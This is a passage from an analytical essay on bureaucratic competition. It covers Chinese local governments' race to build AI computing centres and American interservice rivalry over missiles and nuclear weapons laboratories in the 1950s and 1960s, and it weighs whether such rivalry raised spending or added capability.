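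Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) doubted the whole account in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They built a career database for members of the Central Committee, the party's body of nearly 400 senior officials and alternates, and found no evidence that strong economic growth earned a higher rank. Ties to top leaders, education and provincial revenue mattered more.

Both studies could be right. Li and Zhou looked at who kept, lost or left a provincial post in the early decades of reform, while Shih and colleagues looked at rank within the national elite. Growth may help an official rise through provincial posts but matter less near the top. Alternatively, powerful patrons may send their protégés to provinces that are about to boom, which would make growth look like the cause of promotions they would have received anyway.

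Neither study shows whether the party promotes officials who build AI data centres. But a tournament can work even if the party doesn't do so reliably, as long as mayors believe that it might.

### Chinese local governments and the computing boom

In July 2025, at a meeting on urban development, President Xi Jinping complained that local officials who wanted new projects always proposed the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

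A year later, many places still were. Their plans usually give computing capacity in exaflops, where one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.

- In Gansu, in the north-west, the provincial government told its legislature that the data centres at Qingyang should pass 150 exaflops in 2026, as Hu and Ma (2026), in *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects*, reported.
- Chongqing's municipal government set a target of 100 exaflops by 2027 in a plan issued in June 2026.
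- In the town of Shatian in Guangdong, officials announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) data and computing park on a barren island.
- In Jiashan, a little-known county next to Shanghai, the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre has opened with 15 exaflops, and its capacity should eventually double.

*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes the Shatian and Jiashan projects and a nationwide scramble in which some big cities are losing investment to towns and counties.

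Local governments also subsidise the companies that use the machines. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for *compute vouchers*, which companies can use to help pay for computing, according to Lian (2026). The city has also set up a 3 billion yuan fund to invest in information technology. In Beijing, the city and its districts coordinate their vouchers, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026). Several western provinces offer steep discounts on electricity to AI companies that use Chinese chips, as Tom's Hardware's *China shifting massive AI data center complexes to rural provinces* reports.

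Subsidies differ in their effect on the total. A compute voucher may fill a half-empty data centre without leading anyone to build a new one. An electricity discount may bring new investment to China or just move a data centre from one province to another. Hohhot's subsidies are also small, at 128 million yuan a year. Leading private computing companies have invested more than 200 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia, according to Xinhua's *From potato capital to token city* (2026). The subsidies are unlikely to have attracted much of that, and cheap land and power probably mattered more.

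Guizhou, in the south-west, looks more like the case the tournament model describes. The province has invested heavily in data centres, and its economy grew by an average of 7.4 per cent a year over the past decade. TechRadar's *China is shifting its new data centers to rural Eastern locations* reports that its wages grew more slowly than those of almost any other province, and that it carries one of the heaviest public debts in China, partly because of its spending on infrastructure and incentives. A leader who wanted a good growth figure and expected to move on might well choose this path, but so might the leader of a poor province who believed that data centres would attract other businesses. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* quotes Andrew Stokols, a researcher at Singapore Management University, who doubts that data centres have a large effect on local jobs.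 Residents who spoke to journalists in Guizhou were more positive, and mentioned new roads and work close to home.

China's ministries may be competing too, though there is less evidence for it. Four national agencies jointly issued the 2021 plan for a network of computing hubs, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. They included the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In 2025 the ministry published its own plan to connect the country's public computing by 2028. The NDRC has been drafting a plan for a national network that would link scattered sites by the same year. The published plans don't show whether the two bodies are competing for control or have divided the work, with one setting technical standards and the other arranging construction.

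### Empty racks and scarce chips

Across China, 71.4 per cent of data-centre racks were in use at the end of June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), leaving more than a quarter idle. This is only a rough guide to how much AI computing goes to waste, because the figure covers data centres of all kinds and a rack can count as in use while its chips do very little.

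In November 2026 *Study Times*, a publication of the Central Party School, complained that some local governments had rushed to secure land and buy chips without working out what customers needed. Some companies backed by local governments had filled their AI centres with mid-range and low-end chips that couldn't keep up with new models, while advanced computing remained scarce. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, also described temporary shortages alongside long-term idle capacity. It blamed a mismatch between regions and the difficulty of managing different kinds of chip together.

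This is roughly what one would expect if officials were competing to have a data centre rather than to run a useful one. But some data centres would be partly empty now even if mayors had not been seeking promotion. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Korea Times, found that many older data centres were built for ordinary servers and would be expensive to refit for AI. A local government might also have bought sensible chips in 2023 that were out of date by 2026.

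Small centres are less useful for AI than their combined capacity suggests. Training a large model requires many chips in one place with fast connections between them, and People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) describes the capacity of the individual cluster as decisive for training. Ten towns with 1,000 chips each can't easily match one site with 10,000. Small centres can still run finished models for users, because that work divides into small pieces, but only if their chips are good enough.

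Total capacity has nevertheless grown very quickly. GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026) puts China's AI computing at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had reached 2,185 exaflops, 37 per cent more than six months earlier and, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026), 2.8 times the level of a year before. In those six months, the number of clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips rose from 42 to 52, and a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips came into use. The large clusters very likely made China's AI developers more capable. The local centres that *Study Times* described are much less certain to have done so, though they all count towards the national total.

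### National orders and private customers

Provinces may build the same things because Beijing tells them to. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other central bodies, set national computing targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that China should achieve superiority in AI and improve its own chips, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In the same year that Xi asked whether every province should be developing AI, China's cabinet sent all provincial governments instructions for spreading AI through the economy, in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025).

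A provincial leader who received those instructions would have built something even if he had no rivals and no hope of promotion, so similar plans in every province are weak evidence for a tournament. The national targets also partly reflect foreign competition. Guo Liang, chief engineer at a research institute that specialises in cloud computing and big data, told People's Daily that planners had considered technological competition and security as well as the needs of industry. To that extent, the action-reaction model explains the national push, and rivalry between provinces would explain only how each province responded.

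Demand is the other large part of the explanation. In March 2026 China's AI services were processing more than 140 trillion *tokens* (the fragments of text and other data that AI models read and produce) a day, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). Some models need far less computing per token than others, so tokens don't measure computing directly, but growth on that scale would have required a great deal of new capacity in any country. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) put the "scale" of the core AI industry, meaning its revenue or output, at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up by over 30 per cent.

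Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia once known mainly for potatoes, shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Its government adopted a three-year plan to become a "token city" in November 2025, and by August 2026 it had signed 109 computing-centre projects, according to CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026). This looks like the local ambition that Xi had complained about, but the city also has cheap wind and solar power, air cold enough to cool servers for nearly ten months a year, and a fast cable to Beijing. Xinhua reports that its data centres help to train models for ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu, which all have good commercial reasons to be there. Electricity use by the city's computing industry rose by 90 per cent in the first half of 2026, which suggests that many of the machines were running.

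Its revenue figures are less helpful. Xinhua reports that the industry's revenue grew by 12 per cent in the first half of the year, while CGTN reports growth of 40.3 per cent from January to August. If both figures covered the same companies, revenue in July and August must have roughly doubled, or more, from a year earlier. The two outlets may have counted different companies, but either way these figures are not good enough to prove that Ulanqab's boom pays for itself.

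National investment figures have a similar problem. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, and a spokesperson said it would come mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). But "enterprises" can include state-owned telecoms companies and computing companies that city governments set up and back, so the investment may not reflect private demand.

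Local rivalry probably added some spending that neither Beijing nor private customers asked for, most likely on the centres with unsuitable chips. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it added. A proper test would compare places whose leaders could still be promoted with similar places whose leaders were close to retirement. If rivalry matters, the first group should have built more computing centres and left more of them empty.

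### Beijing's efforts to coordinate

The central government has tried to direct the competition without losing the investment. The 2021 plan led to eight national hubs, which held more than 80 per cent of AI computing capacity by March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). By then, a national platform that monitors computing centres and sends work to them had connected about 72 per cent of capacity. If a company in Shanghai can easily use a half-empty centre in Gansu, Shanghai has less reason to build another one. Some local governments have begun to cooperate in this way themselves. Chongqing, for example, has a scheme to use computing from Xinjiang, in the far west.

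Planners have also made it harder to start a project. Large data centres now need national approval before construction, according to BloombergNEF research cited in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). Operators in the hubs must meet minimum utilisation rates, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the same research. DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NDRC and the National Energy Administration began requiring developers to plan new data centres together with renewable power projects. The NDRC has also promised to cut waste, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026), and to let market forces play the decisive role, according to Zhang's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

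Yet Beijing has also given local officials new reasons to build. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing, about six times the capacity at the end of 2025. When Xi visited Ulanqab on 16 October 2026, he warned against blind competition and development that ignored local conditions. But he also called for builders to finish the next round of projects on schedule, so ambitious mayors could cite his remarks to support almost any project.

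Beijing's funding of the network could bring back the shared-budget problem. In June 2026 officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. According to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), at least 80 per cent of the technology would be Chinese, which would squeeze out the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Most of the money would come from central government debt and state investment funds, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The plan was at an early stage and its details could change. But if Beijing pays for data centres and provinces host them, each of the 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland will get the local benefits of its own sites and bear only a small part of the cost. Under the law of 1/n, they should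 all ask for too much.

Local debt creates a milder version of the same problem. China's local governments had 14.3 trillion yuan of hidden debt at the end of 2023, much of it in companies they control. Beijing has been letting them replace it with official bonds that are easier to repay, and the hidden total had fallen to 6.5 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. The local governments still owe the money, but a mayor who has seen Beijing ease the burden once may expect it to do so again and worry less about whether a data centre will cover its costs.

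National approval of large projects comes closest to a hard limit, because planners can refuse one province's data centre when another province has already built enough. But it may miss much of the waste. If only large projects need approval, a local government can still build several small data centres, and small centres with middling chips are the least likely to be useful for training large models.

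## Rival missile programmes and weapons laboratories in the Cold War

Historians of the American missile programmes of the 1950s can read the armed services' proposals, the defence secretaries' rulings and notes of meetings with the president, whereas outsiders can only guess what Chinese mayors tell their superiors about data centres. The services were fighting over a new technology whose uses nobody yet understood, as agencies now are over AI.

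### The Key West agreement

In March 1948 James Forrestal, the first US Secretary of Defense, met the chiefs of the armed services at Key West, Florida, to decide which service would do what. The Air Force had been independent for less than a year. According to *The United States Air Force* (Wolf, 1987), two disputes had held up an agreement: whether the Navy's carrier aircraft should share in strategic bombing, and whether the Army or the Air Force should lead the defence of the country against air attack. Forrestal and the chiefs settled both mainly in the Air Force's favour, though the Army kept its anti-aircraft guns and the Navy its aircraft. President Truman approved the result in April.

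The chiefs gave each service primary functions and some "collateral" ones, in which it would help another service. A service could cite a collateral function to strengthen its case for forces it had already requested, but not to justify extra ones. The chiefs evidently expected overlapping missions to lead to bigger requests. This rule was probably very hard to enforce, since a planner who wants more aircraft can usually find a primary function for them.

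The agreement divided the work mainly by whether a service fought on land, at sea or in the air. Long-range missiles didn't fit this division because they were launched from the ground like shells but could hit distant cities like bombs. The Army could call them artillery, and the Air Force could call them bombers without pilots. In 1949 the chiefs tried to classify missiles by what they would replace. The Army would get those that replaced artillery, and the Air Force those that replaced most of its aircraft. But the services could disagree about what a missile replaced. When the chiefs reviewed 24 missile projects in 1950, they recommended dropping only seven as weapons.

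Forrestal had left it to the Secretary of Defense to reassign functions when technology changed. His successors tended to ask the chiefs to agree on an answer, which left the competing services to divide the functions among themselves. In 1954 three officers, one from each service, redrafted the missile rules in about a month. They allowed the Army missiles for use against "tactical targets" in its zone of combat operations, but didn't say how deep that zone was. Deveraux (2021), in *Whose Role is it Anyway?*, blames this vagueness for much of what followed and finds that the Army exploited it. Deveraux is an Army officer, so this judgement doesn't favour his own service.

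Key West therefore supports the shaping claim. Wolf thought the services' disputes reflected a struggle for priority within budget limits set by others, as we would expect when the total budget is fixed. Some of the disputes also came from honest differences about how to fight a war, so even here money was only part of the cause. The agreement's basic division of roles has lasted, and Defense One's *It's time for a new Key West agreement* (2025) was still calling for a revision 77 years later.

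### The Air Force's preference for bombers

The Air Force had won the strategic bombing mission, but many of its leaders were not eager to carry it out with missiles. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command from 1948 to 1957, put ballistic missiles last among his command's funding priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* (2013). He preferred to spend the money on weapons that would help his bombers reach their targets. He said that the Atlas, the first American *intercontinental ballistic missile* (ICBM), would become reliable only after long experience in the field, but his priorities would have kept it from getting that experience.

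In *Developing the ICBM*, Beard (1976) argued that the United States could have had the missile considerably earlier, and that the Air Force's attachment to piloted bombers was a main cause of the delay. This is the best-known bureaucratic explanation of the delay, and it fits Halperin's idea that an organisation neglects work outside what it sees as its essence.

The delay also has a good technical explanation. Early atomic bombs were heavy and weak by later standards, so a missile would have had to carry a large load across an ocean and land it close to the target. No one could do that in the late 1940s. A hydrogen bomb destroys a much larger area, so once designers could make one light enough, even an inaccurate missile became useful. An Air Force with no sentimental attachment to pilots might also have waited for that. I don't think technology explains all of the delay, because LeMay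 still ranked missiles last after the scientists had changed their minds. But Beard's argument depends on the missile having been practical earlier, which is doubtful.

Competition from the other services mainly helped to make the Air Force hold on to missiles. In 1946 an Army ordnance general argued that missiles were basically rockets and that airmen, who cared about pilots, had a weak claim to them. Air leaders defended their claim, and some already thought their long-term future lay in guided missiles. But a service can defend a mission without spending much on it. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* lists infighting and tension between agencies, as well as lack of money, among the causes of slow early research. In the Navy, two bureaus and a research laboratory fought over who should develop a ballistic missile. Watson, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory,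 says this was one reason the Navy lost its chance of an early lead.

The timing also counts against the idea that competition from the Army changed the Air Force's mind about the ICBM. The Air Force already had a high-priority programme by February 1955, mainly because scientists and officials feared that the Soviet Union would build an ICBM first. The Army's bid for a 1,500-mile missile came later that year. Earlier Army work on shorter-range missiles may have made some airmen nervous, but fear of a Soviet missile is a simpler explanation. This episode supports the shaping claim and, if Beard is even partly right, is evidence against the capability claim.

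### Thor and Jupiter

The clearest duplication came with the *intermediate-range ballistic missile* (IRBM), which would fly about 1,500 miles and could reach the Soviet Union only from allied countries or from ships. President Eisenhower had asked a panel of scientists under James Killian to study the danger of a Soviet surprise attack. In February 1955 the panel recommended an IRBM as well as the ICBM, and it thought the IRBM could be ready sooner. According to the political scientist Michael Armacost, whom Deveraux cites, there was no military requirement for an IRBM at the time.

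Defense Secretary Charles Wilson was unenthusiastic about big rockets, telling the National Security Council that they cost at least twice as much as a plane and could be used only once. Eisenhower wanted only a few, as a deterrent. Even so, by the end of 1955 the Pentagon had two missile programmes, the Air Force's Thor and the Army and Navy's Jupiter.

The Army had said it needed missiles with a range of no more than 750 miles, but it wanted the longer-range Jupiter largely because it could build it. Its team at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, under the German rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, had already tested a shorter-range missile and was confident it could extend the range. In April 1956 the Army's chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, admitted to Eisenhower that the Army had no clear proposals for using the Jupiter. He said the Army was building it to take advantage of the Redstone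 team's experience, and asked the president not to shut the Army out. As Allison's organisational-routine model predicts, the Army proposed what its engineers already knew how to do.

In August 1956 the Air Force tried to end the competition when its civilian head, Donald Quarles, asked Wilson to limit the Army's missiles to a range of 200 miles. The chiefs couldn't agree, and sent him four separate statements. On 26 November Wilson gave land-based IRBMs to the Air Force and ship-based ones to the Navy, and told the Army not to plan to operate any missile with a range over 200 miles.

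However, Wilson let both the Jupiter and its Air Force rival continue until a technical review could compare them, and made the Air Force pay for land-based IRBMs from fiscal 1958. *History*, an account of the Jupiter programme, notes that the Army was now developing a missile it couldn't use. The Air Force would soon be paying for that work, so the Army had even less reason to stop than agencies that split a bill.

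In 1957 Wilson ordered a committee to merge the two missiles into one, Time reported. Its members were the Army general in charge of the Jupiter, the Air Force general in charge of the Thor, and Wilson's missile adviser. Before they could agree, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The Pentagon then decided to produce both missiles. The Army's supporters said that flight tests had proved the Jupiter, while the Thor had not yet been proved. The Air Force's supporters thought the comparison was bogus. Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1957 article *The Great Missile Hoax* attacked the idea that the two were competing approaches to the same weapon and accused the Army of presenting every routine launch as a triumph.

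The Air Force eventually controlled both the Thor and Jupiter missiles. It supplied 60 Thors to Britain, and the United States placed 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey. All were gone by the end of 1963, as ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles replaced them.

An earlier pair of missiles gives some idea of what the duplication cost. The Air Force's Matador and the Navy's Regulus had practically the same range, speed and explosive power, and each cost $200 million to develop, according to Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles*. Congress had difficulty checking such figures. GAO, its audit office, complained that restrictions on its review of the Air Force's ballistic-missile programme had prevented it from doing its legal duty. Congress was in the position of Niskanen's sponsor, which cannot see an agency's costs, and having two suppliers had not solved that problem.

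Rivalry very probably raised spending on IRBMs, because no one would have asked for the Jupiter on military grounds if the Army had not had a team looking for a larger missile to build. Whether rivalry raised the whole defence budget is less clear. Eisenhower complained to a friend that when he added up each service's "minimum requirements", the total rose at "a fantastic rate", but he spent much of his presidency refusing such requests. Deveraux finds that missile duplication strained a shrinking budget and held back the modernisation of conventional forces. If so, most of the extra money for missiles came from other weapons, and the Jupiter shows that rivalry raised spending on one kind of missile but only that it shaped how the defence budget as a whole was spent. Sputnik loosened the limit on spending, but that was a reaction to the Soviet Union rather than a result of interservice rivalry.

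### The Navy leaves for Polaris

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, joined the Jupiter programme partly because a partnership with the Army helped win money from Congress, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*. But the Jupiter was very large and burned liquid fuel, which is dangerous to keep in a submarine. In November 1956 Burke argued for a separate, smaller missile with solid fuel.

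The Navy's new missile, the Polaris, depended on a small warhead, and the two weapons laboratories disagreed about what they could build. Edward Teller of Livermore was optimistic. J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos thought that 500 kilotons, roughly 30 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, was the most anyone could achieve in time. Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 1* reports that the Navy decided a warhead matching either forecast would do. Rear Admiral William Raborn, who ran the programme, then told Wilson that the Polaris would save half a billion dollars because the Navy would need fewer ships to carry the same firepower. The Army's *History* records that Wilson let the Navy leave the Jupiter programme on 8 December 1956, less than two weeks after his ruling on the Army, although the change might delay the Navy's missile by a year and a half.

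Raborn still had to protect the Polaris from the rest of the Navy, where opponents warned that it would drain the budget and then fail. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) describes how Raborn and his allies presented the Polaris as a distinct programme of national importance, so that other missiles would not look like substitutes. They also brought possible critics into the work, restrained their own short-term demands, and advertised new management methods that reassured outsiders. Raborn thought his job was to get the money and keep other people away from his managers.

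According to Spinardi, the first Polaris submarine went on patrol on 15 November 1960 with 16 missiles that could fly about a thousand miles. Engineering judgement also influenced the design. Planners had considered submarines with as many as 128 missiles. They settled on 16, according to the Naval Submarine League, because more missiles would have been cheaper per shot but riskier to build and less flexible to use.

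| Missile | First developer | Range of first version | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | Air Force | about 1,500 miles | 60 in Britain |
| Jupiter | Army, with the Navy until December 1956 | about 1,500 miles | 30 in Italy, 15 in Turkey |
| Polaris | Navy | about 1,000 miles | eventually 656 on 41 submarines |

The Polaris is better evidence for the capability claim than the Thor or Jupiter, because it gave the United States missiles that an enemy couldn't easily find, which no other American weapon then did. The Navy had lost most of its role in strategic bombing at Key West and had good reason to look for another way to regain it. A single missile agency might have settled for putting Jupiters on surface ships, and would have had less reason to start again with a new fuel.

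But the Navy might have wanted a submarine missile even without a rival. Hiding missiles at sea is a very good idea, and by 1956 light warheads and solid fuel had made it practical. The argument that rivalry mattered is that the Navy needed a nuclear role, so it pursued a difficult project earlier and more persistently than it otherwise would have. I find that plausible, although no one can test what a Navy content with its share would have done.

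### Duplication as a hedge

Defenders of the two IRBMs reject the charge of waste. They argue that it was reasonable to pay for both because nobody knew in 1955 which design would work, and a failure might have been disastrous.

Suppose that each of two programmes has a 60 per cent chance of producing a working missile by the deadline, and that their failures are independent. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so the second programme raises the chance of at least one success from 60 to 84 per cent. If a missile by the deadline is worth $1,000 million and a second programme costs $200 million, the extra 24 percentage points are worth $240 million and the country should pay for both. More generally, if each programme has a chance *p* of success, a missile is worth V and a second programme costs C, duplication pays when *p*(1 − *p*)V is greater than C. It doesn't pay if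 success is already likely, because at a 90 per cent chance each, the second programme adds only 9 points, worth $90 million.

A second programme is also worth less if both programmes can fail for the same reason. Suppose that both rely on the same kind of engine, which has an 80 per cent chance of working, and that with a good engine each programme has a 75 per cent chance of success. Each still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only 75 per cent. The second programme adds 15 points, worth $150 million, which is now less than it costs. The Thor and Jupiter did use closely related engines from one manufacturer. They differed in other ways, including how they protected the warhead from heat during re-entry, where the Army's method proved better.

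So parallel development was defensible, especially early on. Wilson's plan in his November 1956 ruling was the right one: fund both missiles until one could be chosen after a technical review. But once one missile works, a second is no longer needed as a hedge against failure. If the Army's supporters were right that only the Jupiter had proved itself by late 1957, it made sense to drop the Thor, or at most to continue it until it caught up or failed. Hedging cannot explain why the country produced both, with two sets of training, spare parts and ground equipment for 105 missiles. By then each missile had the backing of a service, contractors and members of Congress, and Sputnik had made it embarrassing to cancel any missile that flew.

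The Polaris was a better hedge than the Jupiter because it differed more from the Air Force's land-based missiles. It was launched from submarines, so a Soviet attack that destroyed missiles in Turkey would not have hit one under the Norwegian Sea.

### A thousand Minutemen

The Minuteman was the Air Force's solid-fuelled ICBM, kept in underground silos. Once the missile was nearly ready, the argument turned to how many to buy. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and he enlarged the American programmes soon after taking office in January 1961.

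Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, brought economists to the Pentagon to compare the services' programmes. His 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* listed each service chief's initial recommendations for fiscal 1963 beside McNamara's own figures.

| Weapon | McNamara | Army | Navy and Marines | Air Force | Joint Chiefs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
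| Minuteman in silos | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 | 300 |
| Mobile Minuteman | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Skybolt, a missile for bombers | 92 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| Titan, a larger ICBM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The Army and Navy did not want more of the money to go to the Air Force. They wanted one-sixth as many Minuteman missiles as the Air Force did, and none of its other three weapons. In this case, rivalry led them to argue for restraint, as one would expect when each service thinks a rival's gain will be its own loss.

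But when the chiefs made a joint recommendation, they accepted the Air Force's figures for three of the four weapons and compromised on the fourth. This looks rather like legislators voting for one another's projects, though the chiefs may have changed their minds after discussion, and their chairman had favoured most of the same numbers from the start. An official who saw only the joint recommendation would not have known that two services had wanted so little. Over five years the services' proposals would have cost $9.7 billion, or nearly a third, more than McNamara's $31.3 billion.

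The best-known story about the final number of missiles comes from the journalist David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). The chiefs wanted 3,000 missiles and McNamara was asking for 950, but White House aides had worked out that 450 would be just as effective. When Kennedy asked him about this, McNamara agreed with the aides but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The story depends on what people remembered years later, and it may be too neat. But *Politics and Force Levels* (Ball 1980), the standard study of the decision, also treats the size of the missile force as the product of political bargaining as much as of strategic calculation.

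As late as 1963, officials were considering a planned total of 1,200 Minuteman missiles. McNamara later held the force at 1,000, a round number that suggests it was not the result of a calculation. The Polaris fleet grew at the same time. Shapley reports in *Promise and Power*, her biography of McNamara, that Kennedy's March 1961 plan for 29 submarines and 464 missiles later grew to 41 submarines and 656 missiles.

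If Halberstam's account is roughly right, the Air Force and its allies in Congress got more than twice as many Minutemen as analysts thought sufficient. That supports a version of the spending claim, though the cause was one service's demands and political strength more than competition between services. The Navy's Polaris missiles gave McNamara a reason to buy fewer Minutemen, but they may also have made the Air Force more anxious to secure its order. If 450 missiles would have been as effective, the rest added very little usable capability.

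McNamara also defended the size of the force as a hedge. By late 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than Kennedy had feared, but the Soviets could have built many more within a few years. This was a reasonable argument for being able to increase production quickly, but a weaker one for building all the missiles at once, because the United States could have waited to see what the Soviet Union did. McNamara might have answered that silos take years to build and that Congress was unlikely to be patient.

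### A second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos was the only American laboratory designing nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb the following January. Teller, the bomb's keenest advocate, thought the work was going too slowly and campaigned for a second laboratory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) also says that it was founded because the Soviet test and the Korean War had made it urgent to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb.

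The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, did not want a second weapons laboratory. Its chairman, Gordon Dean, and its best-known adviser, Robert Oppenheimer, were the leading opponents. The Air Force supported Edward Teller, who wanted the laboratory. David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, helped Teller get a meeting with the Secretary of Defense in March 1952, as Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) describes. The Air Force had a lot to gain from a second supplier of bombs, and the AEC would pay for it.

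In *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, Hacker (1993), who was the laboratory's historian, considers this usual story partisan and incomplete, and gives more of the credit to Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. In 1950 Lawrence had persuaded the AEC to build an enormous particle accelerator at a disused naval air station in Livermore, California, to make material for bombs at a time when the United States depended heavily on foreign uranium. The prototype was 60 feet long and 60 feet across, and it never ran without trouble. Prospectors then found plenty of uranium in Colorado, which removed much of the need for the accelerator, and the AEC ended the project in August 1952.

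By then Lawrence had a site, a contract and a group of young physicists who had impressed the AEC with their measurements at a nuclear test in 1951. When the AEC could no longer resist pressure from Teller and the Air Force, Lawrence could offer a cheap second laboratory that was almost ready to start. Dean and Oppenheimer both later said this helped change their minds. The new laboratory opened on 2 September 1952, a few weeks after the AEC gave up on the accelerator.

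Livermore began with 123 people, a projected budget of $600,000 and an official role of helping Los Alamos. It tested its first designs in 1953 and 1954, and the explosions were so small that some observers called them "fizzles". The failures seem to have done the laboratory no harm. By 1954 it had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million, twice the previous year's. Its spending grew without much growth in capability, at least for the first two years. Some of the money would probably have gone to Los Alamos if Livermore had not existed, since the government was expanding nuclear work anyway during the Korean War.

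Livermore's later record is much better. In 1955 it shared responsibility with Los Alamos for the warhead of the Navy's Regulus II missile. In 1957 it won the Polaris warhead, which Science & Technology Review (2002), the laboratory's own magazine, calls a turning point in weapon design. The Polaris needed a small warhead, so this is decent evidence for the capability claim. But Los Alamos might also have built a warhead good enough for the Navy, if Mark's more cautious forecast was right. And Livermore contributed nothing to the hydrogen bomb, the original reason for a second laboratory. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found the crucial idea in March 1951, and Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale device two months after Livermore opened.

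In the doctoral thesis *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis (1995) asked why Los Alamos and Livermore, competing weapons laboratories with the same mission, worked so differently. Livermore was newer and less experienced, so it could not easily win work by copying Los Alamos and had a reason to try what Los Alamos had passed over. Francis also wrote an earlier paper on the subject, "Race Horses vs. Work Horses".

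Critics saw the same competition as a cause of the arms race. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), a newspaper feature that draws on Francis's research, makes this charge in its headline. A laboratory with no new warhead to design has trouble keeping its staff and justifying its budget. When there are two laboratories, each also risks losing the next assignment to the other, so each has a reason to offer the armed services a smaller, lighter or more powerful warhead before they ask for it. If one laboratory refuses a service's request, the service can try the other.

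This mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to test with evidence from the 1950s. The services were ordering missiles, torpedoes, shells and demolition charges, many of which needed new warheads whatever the laboratories wanted. Much of that demand came from the services' own rivalry. To show that the laboratories added to this demand, one would have to find designs that they proposed before the services took them up, and show that a single laboratory would not have proposed them. The shaping claim is easier to support, since Livermore took up ideas that Los Alamos had left alone.

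As a hedge, the second laboratory had one clear advantage over the second IRBM. The Thor and the Jupiter were similar missiles built for the same purpose, while Livermore deliberately pursued different designs from Los Alamos, so the two laboratories were less likely to fail together. Livermore's early fizzles are a weak objection, because people who try riskier designs should expect to fail more often. It is harder to decide when to close a second laboratory. A missile either works or doesn't, so a defence secretary can close the losing programme, even if Wilson failed to. A laboratory always has another uncertain design ahead of it, so its supporters can make the same case for keeping it every year. Both laboratories still design American nuclear weapons.

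## Threat estimates as budget arguments

The armed services that competed to build American missiles in the 1950s also helped to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Air Force usually gave the highest figures, and a large Soviet missile force was a strong argument for a large American one. *Threat inflation* means presenting an opponent as stronger or more dangerous than the evidence warrants. It is one way agencies competing for shares of a budget could also enlarge the total, by persuading the sponsor that the country needs more.

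### How an estimate can enlarge a budget

Congress can't inspect an enemy's missiles, so it relies on intelligence officers to tell it what the enemy has. Many of those officers work for the military service that would receive any money Congress spends in response. According to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile dispute, the US government in the early 1950s left military intelligence largely to the armed services and confined the CIA mostly to economic and scientific questions. Officials therefore had to ask the US Air Force how many bombers the Soviet Union was building.

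An agency in this position has little to lose by overestimating the threat. If the enemy turns out to be weak, the agency still has its new weapons and can claim that they deterred an attack. If it underestimates the threat and the enemy turns out to be strong, its leaders may lose their jobs or the country may lose a war.

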